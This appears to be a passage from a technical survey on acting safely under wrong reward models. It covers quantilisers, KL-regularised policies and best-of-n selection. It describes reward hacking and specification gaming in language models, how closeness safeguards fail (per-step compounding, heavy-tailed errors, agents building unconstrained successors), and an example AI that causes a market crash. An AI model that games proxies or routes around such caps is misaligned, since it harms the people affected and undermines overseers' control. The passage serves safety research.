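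Fixed optimism can also work with a badly wrong model, because a model can predict payoffs badly and still lead the learner to the right action. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives examples in which the model's errors are larger than the differences between the arms' payoffs, yet the regret per round of LinUCB, an optimistic rule for linear bandits, still goes to zero. In the worst case, though, total regret grows in proportion to the model's error and the number of rounds.

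Rules tuned for the lowest average regret tend to be fragile, whether or not they randomise. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) finds that they most often incur very large regret when the best arm does poorly early on by chance and they then hardly ever try it again. If the model of the payoffs is correct, the chance of a regret above $x$ falls roughly as $1/x$, and doubling the amount of exploration makes it fall at least as fast as $1/x^2$. The paper recommends a UCB rule with a larger bonus, which doesn't require randomisation.

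More exploration does not help a learner whose model rules out the truth. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) tests an optimistic rule that uses earlier data to set a ceiling on each arm's average payoff. The four arms pay 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35 on average. With a correct ceiling of 0.63 for the best arm, regret grows only logarithmically. A ceiling of 0.54 is too low but still above the second-best arm's average, so regret grows faster but still logarithmically. With a ceiling of 0.45, which is below that average, the rule chooses the second-best arm almost every time and loses about 0.1 per round.

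Thompson sampling would make the same mistake, because if its prior rules out payoffs above 0.45 for the best arm, it never chooses that arm over one known to pay 0.50. EXP3 would avoid the mistake because it uses no earlier data. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most 333, while the rule with the false ceiling loses about 1,000.

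## Limiting damage by staying close to a trusted distribution of actions

EXP3 can recover from a false model because it keeps trying every action, but this is reasonable only if no single trial can do serious harm. A decision-maker who fears such harm needs a safeguard that works before any outcomes are observed and that covers harms missing from every model on the list.

Randomising can limit the damage from a wrong model if there is a trusted source of actions (the baseline), such as a competent person who rarely does harm. A rule that never makes any action much more likely than the baseline does cannot cause much more harm on average than the baseline, whatever kind of harm is involved.

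### Taylor's quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind in 2015 and called it a quantiliser. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a baseline distribution $D$ over actions and a utility model $U$, which may be wrong. It ranks the baseline's actions by $U$, keeps the best ones up to a total baseline probability of $q$, and draws one of them with probability

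$$Q(a)=\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If the cut-off falls within an action's share, that action gets the remaining probability. With $q=1$ the rule matches the baseline, and as $q$ approaches zero it selects the best action that has nonzero probability under the baseline.

The figures below are invented. Suppose that cornering the market causes a crash, which the utility model ignores.

| Trading plan | Estimated profit | Baseline | Quantiliser, $q=0.1$ | Maximiser |
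|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the market | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Bet on a few firms | 12 | 4.9% | 49% | 0 |
| Buy after careful research | 10 | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The quantiliser doubles the baseline's estimated profit, from 5.7 to 11.9, and raises the chance of a crash from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

### The bound on hidden costs

Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the cost of action $a$ that the utility model leaves out. Since $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action,

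$$\sum_aQ(a)c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_aD(a)c(a).$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the baseline's. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and $q=0.01$, setting $c$ to 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for the rest bounds the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand. The bound holds for any utility model, provided the costs are fixed before the action is drawn.

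A rule that gives some action more than $1/q$ times its baseline probability cannot have this guarantee, because that action might be the only costly one. For example, always taking an action with a baseline probability of 0.001 could multiply the expected cost by 1,000. A quantiliser gets the most estimated utility possible under the cap by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions to the cap first.

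Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the choice as a worst-case problem. If the baseline's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, a quantiliser guarantees

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac kq,$$

and for a suitable $q$ no other rule guarantees more. Suppose that the baseline's estimated utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The guarantee is then $1-q/2-k/q$, which is highest at $q=\sqrt{2k}$. With $k=0.02$, the best $q$ is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.80, while imitating the baseline guarantees 0.48. Once $k$ reaches 0.5, imitation is best.

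The guarantee weakens if the utility model can also miss benefits. Suppose the baseline takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of 1,000. Its average hidden cost is zero, but a quantiliser with $q=0.5$ might always take the harmful one. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden costs are limited, either imitation or plain maximising has the best guarantee.

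### Whole plans and single steps

A quantiliser that ranks whole plans keeps the factor $1/q$ however long the plans are. One that quantilises each of $T$ steps separately can multiply the probability of a sequence by $1/q$ at every step, so the bound becomes

$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_T)\ \le\ \frac{D(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{q^T}.$$

Suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin 20 times to choose between left and right, and one particular series of turns causes a disaster. The baseline's chance of disaster is about one in a million. With $q=1/2$ at each step, the quantiliser always takes the turn that its utility model ranks higher. If those turns form the disastrous series, disaster is certain. Quantilising whole series with $q=1/2$ would only raise the chance to about two in a million.

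Ranking every possible plan is rarely practical. A method that needs less computation works if the hidden cost adds up over the steps and depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, its total expected cost is $\sum\mu(s,a)c(s,a)$. This total is therefore still at most $1/q$ times the baseline's if no $\mu(s,a)$ exceeds $1/q$ times the baseline's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies such costs in Markov decision processes. It shows that the best policy can depend on the current state alone when later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding that policy. The disaster after 20 turns is not such a cost, because it depends on the whole series.

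### Policies rewarded for staying close

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, often limits departures from a baseline $\pi_0$ with a penalty instead of a cap. For a single decision with reward $r(a)$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)-\frac1\beta R(\pi\|\pi_0),\qquad R(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{\beta r(a)}$, so a lower $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the baseline $\pi_0$. The entropy penalty here applies to the decision-maker's action probabilities, rather than to nature's choice of model as in robust control.

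Some methods instead reward a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. With $K$ actions, entropy equals $\log K$ minus the policy's relative entropy from the uniform distribution, so rewarding it amounts to keeping the policy close to a uniform baseline.

Both kinds of policy maximise a worst case over rewards. Suppose nature can lower the reward of each action by $\Delta(a)$, where a negative $\Delta(a)$ is an increase, as long as

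$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\ \le\ 1.$$

Because the logarithm is concave, every such change satisfies

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[\beta\Delta(a)-\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big]\ \le\ \log\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\ \le\ 0.$$

Nature can therefore lower the policy's expected reward by at most $R(\pi\|\pi_0)/\beta$, and choosing $\Delta(a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ lowers it by exactly that much. The penalised objective thus equals the policy's worst-case value. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set of altered rewards. In problems with many steps, the limit on nature applies separately in each state.

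Take two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, a fair coin as the baseline, and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Expected reward as given | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| First action with probability 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The last policy solves the penalised problem. The worst-case change to the rewards under this policy lowers the first by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both actions have a reward of 1.62.

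Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general version for any concave objective, in which nature is penalised for changing the rewards. They emphasise that the regularised policy is also optimal under the worst-case reward. This is a weak property by itself, because when both actions have a reward of 1.62, every policy is optimal, just as Alice was indifferent between several treatments under the least favourable prior.

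*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves the result for entropy, but its set of rewards is harder to interpret. In the two-action example, adding entropy without subtracting $\log2$ gives a "worst case" of 2.31, which is higher than the reward for either action. Nature can reach this figure only by raising both rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that such a policy is robust only to increases in reward, and that stronger regularisation can then appear to make a policy less robust. Measuring from a uniform baseline removes both oddities without changing the best policy.

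In one of their simulations, Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. With shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy rewarded for entropy still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Their proof of robustness to changes in how the world responds to actions requires a different, more pessimistic reward. Calculating that reward generally requires knowing how random the next state is. They do not establish whether the policies are robust to the sets of models used in robust control.

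### How much the altered rewards can differ

The set of altered rewards is unlimited in one direction, since nature may raise any reward as far as it likes. But the most it can lower the reward of a single action is

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac1{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this is 0.69 for an action with a baseline probability of one half and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. The set therefore excludes the case where a rare action's true reward is −1,000. Jensen's inequality also turns the limit on $\Delta$ into $\sum_a\pi_0(a)\Delta(a)\le0$, so the theorem assumes that the baseline performs, on average, at least as well as the reward model predicts.

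A limit on relative entropy also protects less well against disaster than a cap on probability ratios. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ has a relative entropy of $\log100$, or 4.6, from its baseline, and could raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to at most one in ten thousand. Another policy with the same relative entropy could raise it to 38 per cent. With $\beta=1$ and equal rewards for all harmless actions, the penalised policy would reach about that level if the reward model mistakenly scored the disastrous action about 13 higher than the harmless ones.

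*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that chance is $1/x^2$, so that the baseline produces an error above a million with probability one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand, and otherwise copies the baseline, gains at least about 1,000 in measured reward. Its relative entropy from the baseline is only 0.02, even though it makes these errors a billion times more likely. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, it does no better than the baseline.

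Replacing each reward by its rank avoids this problem. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores each language model output by the share of baseline outputs it beats, so scores lie between 0 and 1. With penalty weights $1/\beta$ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, training raises the probability of only the top 23, 5 and 1 per cent of outputs. The formula for the best policy also implies that no output becomes more than about 10, 100 or 1,000 times as likely as before. This makes the policy a smooth version of a quantiliser, with a similar bound on hidden costs.

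Keeping each step close to the baseline is weaker than keeping the whole output close. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves a limit on the log of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its baseline probability, and this limit grows in proportion to the reply's length. If the limit is 0.01 per token, it is 5 for a reply of 500 tokens, so the reply can become about 148 (e^5) times more likely than under the baseline.

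*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) directly specifies the set of possible true rewards as those correlated with the measured reward under the baseline. It then optimises for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

### Is the baseline safe enough?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate the baseline's expected cost. As a designer lowers $q$, performance appears to improve while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails. Human actions are an obvious baseline, but a designer usually has a record of only some of them and must train a model to predict the rest.

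Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a relative-entropy penalty can be unreliable when the baseline is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. Using a prediction as the baseline can also weaken a quantiliser's protection. Suppose a person would take a disastrous action once in a billion decisions, but a cautious predictor with limited data gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser's chance of taking the action is at most one in ten million if the baseline is the person, and at most 1 per cent if it is the prediction. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem may matter in practice, though systems at the time were too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

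Even with an accurate baseline, increasing the risk by a factor of $1/q$ may be too much when the harm is grave or the risk is repeated. A baseline with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each decision has about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ at each decision could have a 63 per cent chance.

An AI system might also build another system that lacks the safeguard. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilising agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so were bizarre under the baseline. The cap covers delegation like any other action, but it gives little protection if the baseline is the behaviour of engineers who often build maximisers.

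A cautious fixed action can also be better than staying near the baseline. In the example where quantilising guaranteed 0.80, suppose the decision-maker knows that one action has no hidden cost and an estimated utility of 0.85. Taking that action guarantees 0.85, and mixing in riskier ones would lower the guarantee. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* defends quantilising for the opposite situation, where a safe baseline is easy to specify but the decision-maker knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

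Another cautious approach is to lower the scores of doubtful actions. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models with two kinds of reward model. A penalty for moving away from the baseline improved results considerably when the reward model was an ordinary one, but the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model had been trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar replies.

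### Results from simulations and language models

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a program that maximised this reward fell over. The quantilisers achieved higher true scores than the maximiser in all three tasks. Their results against imitation were mixed, although Carey writes in the abstract that quantilising outperformed the baselines. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned the top-ranked behaviour from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilisers.

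How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment in a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought. A program can avoid training by drawing $n$ actions from the baseline and taking the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. An action can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ draws, so its probability is at most $n$ times its baseline probability. A quantiliser with $q=1/n$ has the same cap, but its actions rank slightly higher on average. With $n=100$, best-of-$n$ averages the 99.0th percentile of the baseline and the quantiliser the 99.5th.

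As $n$ grows, the cap loosens and the method becomes more likely to choose actions whose scores are mistakenly high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward rises with $n$ and then falls. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares best-of-$n$ with a noisier selection rule when the errors are normally distributed. The average error of the chosen reply grows without limit under best-of-$n$, but approaches $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ under the noisier rule, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recommends pessimism about the scores as a remedy.

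*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measures the downside of staying close to a trusted distribution. It reports training a small language model to follow instructions that a program can check, then scoring the quality of the replies, which the basic reward ignored.

| Training | Instructions followed | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 |
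| Reward for following instructions | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Same, with a bonus for replies in a set range of baseline likelihood | 28.8 | 4.01 |
| Same, with a bonus that rises with baseline likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 |

The bonus for staying within a range preserved quality but lost about two thirds of the measured gain. Rewarding likelihood directly made quality worse than using no bonus, and replies became more than three times as long as before training. A measure of closeness can become another score for the model to exploit.

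*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for a model with only five possible outputs and a baseline true reward of 0.31. Under one faulty reward, a policy restricted to staying near the baseline reached a true reward of 0.60. Unrestricted optimisation at first did better, peaking at about 0.67, but its true reward fell to 0.40 once optimisation was strong. Under a second faulty reward, the restricted policy's true reward fell to 0.04, because it could shift to a harmful output without departing far from the baseline.
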